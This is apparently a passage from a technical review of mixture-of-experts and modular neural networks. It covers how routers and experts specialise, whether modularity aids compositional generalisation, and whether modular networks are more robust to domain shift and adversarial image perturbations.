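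*RouterInterp* supports Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's view that routes depend on hidden states and seldom match human categories, but gives reason to be less pessimistic about understanding them. One language model described each expert from its features, and another used the descriptions to predict when the expert would run. The average F1 was 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE. Predictions from lists of frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting that the expert runs would score 0.26. The descriptions capture a good part of the routing, but far from all of it.

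### How routers and experts shape each other

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, studied how training produces the routes. Each expert has a row of the router's matrix, r, and its score for a token is the product of r with the hidden state x. The expert's own first step also multiplies x by rows of parameters, w. When an expert runs on a token, the prediction error changes both in the same direction:

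change in r = (a number) × x

change in w = (another number) × x

Training updates an expert's row in the router and its input parameters only when the expert runs. Over time, both become weighted sums of the hidden states of the tokens that the expert processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

In tests of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B on the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, the higher an expert's router score for a token, the more strongly the expert's first step responded to it. In OLMoE, researchers also removed the router's direction from the input of the selected experts without changing which experts ran or their weights. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the error by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for removing other directions that the experts use. So the router's direction also carries information that the experts rely on.

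A balancing loss disturbs the coupling because it uses every token's x to update every row of the router, including the rows of experts that did not run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point on 50 billion tokens, one with a balancing loss and one with the bias method. Each layer had 64 routed experts. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias method. A similarity of 1 means that rows point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

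The similarity alone does not establish the loss of specialisation that they infer from it. Adding the same vector to every row makes the rows more alike but leaves the routes unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every score. This is expected from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's result about the shared direction. Prediction quality also hardly differed, with a training perplexity of 15.09 for the balancing loss and 15.01 for the bias method.

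Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with running averages to test how much of routing is simply grouping similar tokens. Each expert keeps an average of the hidden states it has processed, and each token goes to the experts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to its own hidden state, with a bias to even out the load. The perplexity was 15.40, only 2.6% worse than with the learned router. The gap was widest for rare tokens and tokens on the border between experts.

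This supports the idea that routing groups tokens by hidden state, although the evidence on training comes from one small design. It also qualifies the claim that specialisation comes from the hidden states rather than the router, because the router's rows and the experts' parameters adapt to the same tokens, and the balancing method changes how the rows develop.

### Documents that share a pool of experts

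Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried to produce specialisation by topic without labelling any topics. They rely on the fact that one document usually stays on one subject. In each mixture-of-experts layer, training works as follows:

1. The router computes routing weights for every token in the document.
2. The program averages these weights over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
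3. It sets the weights of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
4. Each token runs its top k experts from the pool.

The earlier routing weights for "The old clock stopped at noon" average 0.27, 0.52 and 0.22 for the three experts, so a pool of two would hold experts 1 and 2. Expert 3 had the highest weight for "noon", 0.60, but it is outside the pool, so top-1 routing would send "noon" to expert 2, with a rescaled weight of 0.75.

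The pool depends on the whole document, so during training it leaks a little information about later tokens, as expert choice routing does. If the pool size d equals the number of experts, the pool includes every expert and the model routes as usual, so the trained model can generate text without a pool.

A model trained with the pool size fixed at 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, when it used 32 experts, but only 33.6% when it used all 128. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore drew the pool size at random for each document, between the number of experts that run on each token and all 128. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

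Restricting each document to a pool of experts conflicts with load balancing over small batches, which spreads a document's tokens over all the experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min found training unstable until they computed the balance across processors, as Qiu and colleagues had proposed.

The main model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. It was trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers compared it with a standard mixture of experts of the same design, trained on the same data. They state that the full models perform equally well, but the main model's scores are slightly lower.

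| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| School maths | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

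EMO is behind on four of the five scores, by 0.8 to 1.9 points at a trillion tokens, and ahead only on MMLU. It is behind on the same four in the shorter runs, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

The larger difference appears when a user keeps only some of the experts. For each subject, Wang, Bhagia and Min ran a few example questions through the model, ranked the experts by average routing weight and discarded the lowest-ranked ones in every layer. The standard model lost over 10 points on MMLU with 25% of the experts and about 15 with 12.5%, which left it close to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. EMO lost about 1 point with 25% of the experts and about 3 with 12.5%. The last column of the next table shows a standard model that used the document pools only in a final 50 billion tokens of training.

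| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, school maths | Pools added late, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

Late pools gave much of the benefit. With 32 experts, the model with late pools lost 3.5 points, far less than the standard model. Routes may settle early under ordinary training, but a new objective can still change how work is divided among the experts.

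EMO's subsets work only for specific subjects. On the named MMLU subjects, in the shorter runs, they matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. They did worse than those models on a catch-all category called "other", which the MMLU averages leave out. This is what one would expect if the subsets hold knowledge of particular subjects.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped tokens by their routing weights. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, much as in OpenMoE, while in EMO they corresponded to topics such as health, news reporting and US politics. For most pairs of 24 human-labelled web domains, the similarity in expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers.

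### Experts trained on labelled topics

A more direct approach is to sort the training data by topic and give each topic its own expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min name two systems that do this, FlexOlmo (2025) and Branch-Train-MiX (2024), which train experts separately on predefined domains and then merge them into one model. An expert can then work alone on its own subject, but someone has to label the data, and a text that falls between two labels has no obvious place. Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that fixed domains also limit overall performance, although their main tests compare EMO with standard and dense models, not with these two systems.

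Training an expert on one domain does not guarantee that the router will send that domain's inputs to it. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines experts trained on Wikipedia, maths and code with the general Llama 2 model they started from. Without load balancing, the router's probability for the code expert fell to zero on a test of programming problems. With balancing, the probabilities were more even, and the code expert's was slightly higher than the others. The router relied more on the maths expert for competition maths problems, but for school maths it mostly used the code expert and the general model. School maths may need skills that the code expert also learned, in which case the router's division could be more useful than the domain labels.

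Labels can also train the router. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) adds a loss that rewards sending each task to its own expert. Training on prediction error alone, or with a balancing loss, produced no clear match between tasks and experts. With the task loss, each task went mainly to one expert. Accuracy was about the same under all three objectives, and slightly higher with the task loss when there were more experts.

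## The argument that modularity improves generalisation

Much of the hope that modular networks will generalise better rests on one line of reasoning. An agent that has learned to push green boxes and jump over red ones should also be able to jump over green ones, provided it has learned the actions separately from the colours. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, give this example. The reasoning has four premises:

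1. Reusable parts, such as actions and colours, produce the data.
2. A modular network can give each part its own module.
3. Training finds that division.
4. The router picks the right modules for combinations that never appeared in training.

If all four hold, the network can handle new combinations. If one fails, the network may still generalise, but not for this reason.

### The parts behind the data

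In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) support the opening premise with an example from physics. Two balls move almost independently and affect each other strongly only when they collide. Work on causal inference likewise treats the world as a set of mechanisms, any of which can change while the others stay the same.

Goyal and colleagues also argue that a monolithic recurrent network is poorly suited to learning to keep unrelated processes apart. To separate k processes, it has to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is three quarters of them for four processes and 90% for ten. A modular network leaves out those connections from the start.

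Whether real data have such parts is harder to check and seems to depend on the task. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, compared single image classifiers with mixtures of four experts that used top-1 routing. One task was ordinary CIFAR-10 classification, and the other was to tell whether a CIFAR-10 picture had been rotated by 30 degrees. They expected the picture categories to form natural groups in the rotation task, since the signs of a tilted car differ from those of a tilted bird.

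| Network | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, mixture | Rotation, single | Rotation, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 80.7% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.5% | 95.3% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The mixtures helped only on the rotation task. Each expert had the same design as the single network, so the mixtures had about four times as many parameters. The extra parameters did not improve results on ordinary CIFAR-10, but they may account for some of the gain on rotation.

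### What a matching division can save

Chen and colleagues also prove that a mixture can solve a problem that defeats a certain kind of single network. Each input is a set of patches in no fixed order. One patch marks which cluster the input belongs to. Another carries the answer, as that cluster's pattern with a plus or minus sign. A third is a decoy, the pattern of a different cluster with a random sign. With two clusters, these are the cases in which the two signs differ:

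| Input | Cluster marker | Sign of pattern 1 | Sign of pattern 2 | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | + | − | + |
| B | 1 | − | + | − |
| C | 2 | + | − | − |
| D | 2 | − | + | + |

The single network scores each patch separately and adds up the scores, as a two-layer convolutional network does. A and B have the same marker, so to answer both correctly the network must give "+ pattern 1, − pattern 2" a higher total than "− pattern 1, + pattern 2". To answer C and D correctly it must do the reverse, so it gets at least one of the four wrong. The signs differ in half of all inputs, so its accuracy is at most 87.5%, whatever its size. In a mixture, the router can use the marker to send each cluster to an expert that responds only to that cluster's pattern. The proof does not cover deeper monolithic networks, which can compare patches before scoring them.

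Other theory concerns the amount of data. Sampling a function of six inputs at ten values per input takes a million examples. If the function is a sum of three functions of two inputs each, and the learner knows which inputs go together, about 300 examples are enough. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, make this precise for targets of the form

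y(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)

where each Uⱼ reduces an input of m numbers to a few, and yⱼ is one of the k parts. In their model, the data a monolithic network needs grow exponentially with m. For a modular network of the same form as the target, the expected error does not depend on m once the training data outnumber the parameters. With less data, it rises in proportion to m.

The result assumes that the network's output is linear in its parameters, that the modules' outputs are added together, and that the network is divided in the same way as the task. A position paper, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), uses the argument against monolithic models and states the same condition. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) argues that the amount of data a modular system needs depends on the size of its small router, whereas retraining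 one model on mixed data runs into an "interference floor" set by how much the data sources differ.

### Whether training finds the division

In Boopathy and colleagues' experiments, a modular network's performance depended heavily on how it was trained. On a task built from sine waves in several directions, a modular network trained in the ordinary way did worse than a monolithic one. The researchers then added a step before training that adjusts the combination of inputs each module receives to reduce the size of the parameters needed to fit the data, because a wrong combination should need larger parameters.

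From this starting point, the modular network beat both of the others. It also did best on images made of several CIFAR-10 pictures, including unseen combinations of categories. The two modular networks had the same architecture, so the improvement came from the better starting point rather than from more parameters. The amount of data needed still grew with the number of inputs, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training.

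Chen and colleagues found that training alone can produce the division when the clusters are clear. They trained on 16,000 inputs of the kind described above, with four clusters. Dispatch entropy in the table measures how mixed each expert's inputs are. It is 0 if every expert handles a single cluster and 1.39 if the router ignores the clusters.

| Model | Filters in total | Accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
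| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One linear network | 128 | 74.8% | none |
| One nonlinear network | 128 | 72.7% | none |
| One nonlinear network | 512 | 67.8% | none |
| Eight linear experts | 128 | 95.9% | 1.16 |
| Eight nonlinear experts | 128 | 99.99% | 0.008 |

Size cannot explain these gains, because the mixtures had no more filters than the smaller single networks. Specialisation cannot explain all of them either, because the linear experts gained 21 points although their router largely ignored the clusters. The nonlinear experts did specialise. In one run with perfect accuracy, four of the eight experts each received exactly one cluster and the other four received nothing. This run would have scored poorly on a measure of collapse, even though the experts had divided the clusters perfectly.

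Chen and colleagues' proof that training succeeds relies on random noise in the routing and on rescaled updates, which keep experts that receive more inputs from learning faster. This removes the feedback loop that causes module collapse. Mittal and colleagues' learned routers, trained without these measures, fell well short of oracle routing, even on data with exactly one rule per module.

Schug and colleagues asked which training data allow a network to find the parts. In their design, a "teacher" network generates the tasks and a "student" learns to imitate it. The teacher stores M modules, each a full set of parameters for one layer, and builds a task by adding a few of them in chosen proportions:

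W = Σₘ zₘ Θₘ

Here Θₘ is a module and zₘ is its weight in the task. The student has the same structure but is not given the weights. It has to infer them from examples for each task, while learning the modules across all tasks. A hypernetwork is a network that generates another network's parameters. According to the survey *Modular Deep Learning*, the task description given to a hypernetwork can be read as a set of learned routing scores.

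Suppose there are six modules and each task combines two. A student network trained on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 has been trained on every module, but it can still fail on the pair 1–6 because it may store modules 1 to 3 with its hidden neurons in one order and modules 4 to 6 in another. Each group works on its own, but adding module 1 to module 6 then combines settings meant for different neurons. Training on the pair 3–4 as well makes both groups use the same order. Schug and colleagues prove that a student that fits these five pairs perfectly can do every combination of the six modules. Three tasks per pair are enough, with unlimited examples of each, so the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of modules, not the number of combinations.

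The proof requires that training include every module, that the tasks link all the modules, and that the student be the same size as the teacher. A student with as many modules as there are training tasks could use one per task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In experiments, a slightly oversized student learned best. The student recovered the modules less well once it had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons or more than twice its modules, at least for tasks that switch modules on or off.

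With limited data, hypernetworks did well on held-out combinations of modules, while two common monolithic methods did not. When the researchers left one module out of training, the hypernetworks did worse than the monolithic methods, which suggests the hypernetworks' advantage came from using the modules. The hypernetworks also did better on new combinations in two grid worlds, where the student's structure was not designed to match the task.

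Two limits matter for the larger argument. The theory assumes that the student fits its training data perfectly, which Schug and colleagues cannot guarantee gradient descent will achieve. The student also fits the weights to worked examples of each new combination, so a router does not have to choose the modules from a description of the task.

The linking condition may explain a failure in *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), which trained a hypernetwork on puzzles made of rows of coloured cells. The hypernetwork had learned each transformation separately, but it solved almost none of the puzzles that combined two of them. Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks also did poorly when every training task used a single module.

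### Choosing modules for new combinations

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested the last premise with a data set called SQOOP. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, training pairs each left-hand object with only one right-hand object, which gives 144 questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. If A is paired only with K, a network could learn to treat the two as a unit, which is useless for new pairs. Easier versions pair each left-hand object with 2, 4, 8 or 18 others. Every version has a million training examples, so only the variety of pairs changes.

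The modular networks had three modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree layout, two modules each processed the picture for one object, and the third combined their outputs using the relation. In the chain layout, the first object's module fed its output to the second object's module, which fed its output to the relation module.

In the hardest version, the tree layout was almost perfect, while the chain was barely better than guessing. Two leading monolithic designs, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%. The tree and the chain use the same modules, so neither modularity nor size accounts for the gap between them. The tree processes the two objects separately until the last step, so the final module can learn to compare positions regardless of which objects occupy them.

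People had chosen these layouts. Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the chain, starting from different probabilities for the tree. The table shows the hardest version for two types of module. In "residual" modules the question word determines all the parameters, while in "find" modules it only rescales shared ones.

| Starting probability of the tree | Final probability, residual | Error, residual | Final probability, find | Error, find |
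| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Training kept a good layout when it started with one but did not find one from a poor start. A 10% chance of the right layout is generous, because harder tasks have far more than two candidate layouts.

In another test, the tree was fixed and each module learned which words of the question to use. The average error was 27.2% with one partner per object, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. With two partners, nine of ten runs were almost perfect. Slightly more varied training questions therefore removed much of the need for people to assign the words.

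How finely to divide the network is a separate choice. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) compared using one shared module in the middle of the network with using separate modules there for each sub-task. The two worked equally well on the original SQOOP pictures, but the separate modules did significantly better when each picture had only two objects, which gives the network fewer combinations to learn from.

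### Modules that compete for the input

Recurrent independent mechanisms, the design that Goyal and colleagues proposed, needs no layout. It is a recurrent network in which each module has its own parameters and its own memory. At every step:

1. Each module compares its memory with the parts of the current input, plus an empty part made of zeros, and spreads its attention over them.
2. The modules that give the least attention to the empty part become active.
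3. The active modules update their memories, and the others leave theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read a little from the memories of all the modules.

Suppose four modules put 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 of their attention on the empty part, and two may be active. Modules 1 and 3 update because they have the lowest shares, while modules 2 and 4 keep their previous memories. This is top-k routing, except that the scores come from the modules' own memories instead of a separate router.

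On sequences made of distinct, mostly independent patterns, different modules became active for different patterns. The network also generalised well when Goyal and colleagues changed some of the patterns after training, as the argument predicts. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain this, because with the same total memory the design has far fewer recurrent connections than an ordinary network, and the attention adds relatively few. But the design combines separate parameters, competition and limited communication, and its advantage over an ordinary network is not enough to tell which of these matters.

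*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) gives a more detailed answer on SQOOP. Its network is not given a layout. It divides the picture among modules that exchange messages through one shared channel. Each module has a changing "phase" and receives most from modules whose phase is similar.

| Partners per object in training | Modular network | Best of the other models |
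| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.9% | 67.8% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 90.4% |

With eight or more partners, the modular network, a transformer, FiLM and an earlier modular design performed about equally well.

Willems and colleagues then changed one component at a time on the hardest version of the task. Giving all the modules the same recurrent parameters lowered accuracy to 67.0%, about the level of the best competitor. Having fewer parameters may explain some of that drop, and the results varied by several points between runs. Replacing the phases with ordinary matching by content gave 72.5%, so the phases seem to matter little. When modules could not learn to prefer certain parts of the picture, every run stayed at the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to a failure of training rather than a lack of capacity.

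They also swapped the regions between modules in the finished network. Accuracy fell 23 points, again to chance, so the modules had become specialised in some way. The test does not show what each module computes or whether it could be used in another task. The design was also not better in general. It scored 91.9% on a different set of questions about relations between objects, while FiLM scored 95.5%.

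### Whether ordinary networks need modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, question whether a modular architecture is necessary. They used the same kind of teacher as the 2023 hypernetwork study, but their learner was a plain feed-forward network with no modules, which received the input and a description of the task.

The plain network generalised to held-out combinations once it was large enough and was trained on enough tasks. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. In tests with 16 modules and three per task, its predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct answers on new combinations. This held whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence, a scrambled code or a few worked examples.

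Size helped even though larger networks can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy, a plain network can do every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the tasks would take far more neurons. There are about 906,000 ways to choose six modules out of 32, and adding modules increases that number much faster than it increases the neurons needed for the general solution. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find this solution, although it did in these experiments.

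The monolithic methods in the 2023 study failed on similar tasks. The two results are compatible because that study gave each task a limited number of examples, whereas Redhardt and colleagues drew fresh data throughout training.

The plain networks may have learned something like modules anyway. In the networks that generalised, a linear decoder could identify a task's parts from the hidden activations, and the more accurate it was, the better the network generalised. Similarly, four image generators were more likely to draw an unusual combination correctly when its parts were easy to decode from their activations. Redhardt and colleagues also cite *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), which used pruning to look for separate subroutines inside ordinary vision and language networks. This evidence supports the idea that a network has to represent the parts somewhere, but not that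 its designer has to build a module for each.

The main reply is that modules can reduce the amount of training data needed. Redhardt and colleagues accept that architecture matters for efficiency, and their transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feed-forward networks. The SQOOP results fit this view, since the modular designs did better when each object had few partners, and this advantage disappeared as the number of partners grew. On this reading, a well-chosen division into modules makes up for a lack of variety in the training data.

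Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, changed the amount and variety of data separately and found that variety, rather than amount, drove generalisation in vision models. Redhardt and colleagues' networks failed, as the hypernetworks did, when a module was missing from training or when the training tasks fell into unconnected groups. They also did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

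*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) is less favourable to plain networks. It reports that training often misses a compositional solution even where a clean one exists, and finds it only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. Greater size may therefore help only if the architecture is also suitable.

These experiments do not show whether the largest models, trained on ordinary text and images, would gain from a better division into modules. Redhardt and colleagues could control the variety of their data because they wrote the rules that generated it. The parts that make up real data are mostly unknown, so researchers cannot easily tell which combinations the training set already covers.

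## Whether modular networks are more robust

New combinations of familiar parts are only one way inputs can differ from the training data. Researchers who call a modular network robust can mean that it stays accurate on data from a different source, that its answer doesn't change when someone alters the input slightly to mislead it, that it keeps old skills while it learns new ones, or that its answer to one user doesn't depend on what other users send at the same time.

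In each case, an advantage over a dense network could come from modularity (separate parts for separate jobs), sparsity (running only some parts) or extra parameters. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with a dense network of matching size or computation, which many of the experiments lack.

### Data from a different source

*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses DomainBed, a group of image benchmarks that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on all but one domain, then classifies images from the remaining one.

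In their example, grey skin identifies an elephant in a photograph but not in a line drawing, while large ears and a trunk identify it in both. A rule that works in both domains has the form "if this patch shows an ear, check its shape", and a router that picks an expert for each patch follows a rule of the same form. They prove that a network generalises better across domains when its structure fits the rules that hold in all of them. The proof assumes that the training domains cover the features in the new domain.

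They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and replaced the feed-forward blocks in two late layers with six experts each, all copies of the original block. The router picks two experts for each patch. This raised the computation per image only from 4.6 to 4.8 billion FLOPs, but increased the parameters from 21.7 to 33.8 million. The table shows accuracy on the unseen domains for five of the eight data sets, and includes a version with experts in every second layer.

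| Data set | Dense | Experts in two late layers | Experts in every second layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 86.2% | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| VLCS | 79.7% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| OfficeHome | 72.2% | 74.2% | 62.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 42.0% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| DomainNet | 47.3% | 48.7% | 46.4% |

Late experts also beat the dense network on the other three data sets, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Extra parameters alone cannot explain this, because the version with experts in every second layer has roughly 57 million parameters and did worse than the dense network every time. Li and colleagues think object parts are recognisable only in late layers. The small size of the data sets may also matter, since each expert trains on only some of the patches.

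In a harder test, networks were trained on one DomainNet style and tested on the other five. Averaged over all six choices of training style, the experts raised accuracy by about 0.6 points on the unfamiliar styles and 0.7 points on new pictures in the training style. Because the gain was about the same on both, this test doesn't show that the experts made the network more robust to a change of style.

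The experts specialised to some extent. On bird pictures with labelled body parts, the same expert often handled both wings or both legs, and it usually kept that role when the researchers redrew the pictures in other styles. Nobody tested whether this specialisation caused the gain in accuracy.

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, isolate the effect of sparsity by giving both kinds of model the same total number of parameters. In their theory, each input belongs to one of k kinds, and only the features for that kind carry a signal. All the other features contain noise. With one feature per kind, equally common kinds, signal variance s, noise variance v and a correct coefficient of 1, the lowest possible errors are

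mixture with perfect routing: vs / (s + v)

dense linear model: vs / (s/k + v)

With four kinds, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the mixture's error is 0.2 and the dense model's is 0.5. The dense model has to add up all four features, three of which are pure noise. Shrinking its coefficients reduces the noise but also loses part of the signal. Both models have four coefficients, so the mixture's lower error comes from leaving out the three noise features.

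Robustness also depends on the router. If the disturbance looks like a strong signal of another kind, the router picks an expert that doesn't use the real signal. Sun and colleagues show that a dense model can then do better, because it still uses every feature.

Their experiments give mixed support. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of T5, a language model, and then added strong noise. The routed classifier lost less performance than three dense ones on three of four tasks. On SST-2, where the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, it lost 8.6%, compared with 10.6% for the best dense classifier. But on AG News, a news-sorting task, it lost 7.8%, while the best dense classifier lost 3.9%.

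They also report a much larger gain on noisy ImageNet images. At the highest noise level, a mixture of experts scored 59.7% and a dense vision transformer 46.6%, although the two were within half a point on clean images. However, the mixture received images 384 pixels wide and the dense model 224, so the mixture had almost three times as many pixels. The comparison also counts only active parameters. It therefore cannot show whether the advantage came from sparsity, resolution or stored parameters.

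Training a model to cope with poor routes does not necessarily improve its performance on shifted data. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a training method that made the increase in loss 4.3% smaller than in the ordinary model when researchers forced a language model to use the wrong experts. On 60,000 examples from benchmarks outside the training data, the method made the experts more even in quality but left the average loss almost unchanged.

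In earlier work, recurrent independent mechanisms performed well when some patterns in the data changed. In Mittal and colleagues' artificial tasks, perfect routing helped on mildly shifted data, but learned routers fell well short of it. The routers of large language models also become less decisive on scrambled text. The best-supported conclusion is that a correct division into modules helps on shifted data, and that a learned router provides only part of that benefit.

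### Small changes meant to mislead

An adversarial attack makes the small change to an input that is most likely to cause an error, such as altering pixels by amounts too small to notice. A network is harder to attack if a small change in its input cannot change its output much. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the change in input. The function y = 3x has a constant of 3, so moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.03.

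Bubeck and Sellke proved that a function with P parameters that memorises N examples of D numbers each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(ND/P). Quadrupling the parameters halves this minimum. A mixture of experts adds parameters with little extra computation, and in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues asked whether the added parameters make it more robust.

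In the simplest case, each expert is a linear function and the routes are fixed. Suppose there are four experts, and each multiplies its own feature by 1. A dense linear model that replaces all four needs the coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1). Its Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean length of that vector, which is 2, while each expert's constant is 1. With E such experts, each expert's constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E.

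The result requires the data for different experts to point in unrelated directions. Suppose instead that the inputs are 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions, and both have the answer 1. If each input goes to its own expert, the experts need slopes of 1 and −1. The best single line through the origin has a slope of 0 and cannot be attacked, but only because it always outputs 0, which is wrong for both inputs.

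Holding the routes fixed also ignores the router's own weakness. Suppose a slight change to the input of the toy layer raises expert 2's score from 1.99 to 2.01, while expert 1's score stays at 2. Expert 1 still outputs 4 and expert 2 still outputs 1, but a router that selects only the top-scoring expert now switches from expert 1 to expert 2, so the layer's output drops from 4 to 1.

| Selection | Expert 2's score is 1.99 | Expert 2's score is 2.01 | Change |
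| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 at full weight | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Top-2 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| Soft | 2.25 | 2.24 | 0.01 |

When a small change in the input makes top-1 routing switch experts, the output drops by 3. An arbitrarily small change can cause the same drop, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. With top-2 routing, the jump can instead occur where the second and third experts tie.

Soft selection has no jumps but can still be steep. For two tied experts, Puigcerver and colleagues show that the router contributes up to

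¼ × |f₁ − f₂| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

to the steepness, where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the router's parameters for them. Making the router's scores ten times larger makes this term ten times larger too. If the experts give similar answers near the tie, the term is small, and the jump under hard selection is small as well. Robustness to attack therefore favours experts that agree near the boundary between them, while specialisation drives them apart. The theory of ties in router training concerns the same boundary.

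Puigcerver and colleagues tested this on real images by attacking a vision transformer that had 32 experts in every second feed-forward block, with two active per token. It made fewer errors than a dense transformer over a wide range of attack strengths, but a larger dense model roughly matched it.

The paper describes the mixture as more robust than dense models with the same computation, but neither dense model in the comparison matched its computation. The mixture used 12.4 billion FLOPs per image, the smaller dense model 8.9 billion and the larger one 17.9 billion. The mixture also had a lower error rate than the smaller model before any attack, 17.8% against 19.3%, so part of its lead over that model under attack is not due to robustness.

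In the first mixture layer, a standard attack changed up to almost 20% of expert choices, and a stronger one changed up to about 50%. The mixture still kept its advantage, so experts on either side of a routing boundary probably gave similar outputs. Adding experts improved robustness on the large pretraining data set, but only up to 16 experts. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts were about equally robust. Extra parameters therefore explain some of the effect, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly.

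Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, matched sizes more closely. Each of their two experts is half the channels of a dense network's layer, so the mixture stores almost nothing extra except its routers. All the networks in the table went through adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with attacked images as training examples.

| Network | Billion FLOPs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
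| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full dense network | 0.54 | 83.0% | 50.1% |
| Dense network the size of one route | 0.14 | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 0.15 | 78.8% | 45.6% |
| Mixture, alternating adversarial training | 0.15 | 80.2% | 51.8% |

With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture did worse than a dense network the size of one route in all 12 combinations of data set and network. An attacker can change the image to switch the route or to fool the experts on the existing route. Alternating training updates the routers while the experts stay fixed, then the experts while the routers stay fixed. With this training, the mixture beat the small dense network in all 12 combinations and the full dense network in nine. Under a stronger attack, its lead over the full dense network in the table shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4.

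So modules and sparsity don't make an image classifier robust by themselves. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, likewise found that adding experts to image classifiers improved robustness only modestly without adversarial training. With it, robustness rose with the number of experts up to about eight, then declined. Their experts were full-sized copies of the block they replaced, so extra parameters may account for the gains. In some networks, nearly all the images went to a few experts, which received most of the adversarial training. Some of those experts were more robust alone than the whole mixture with its router.

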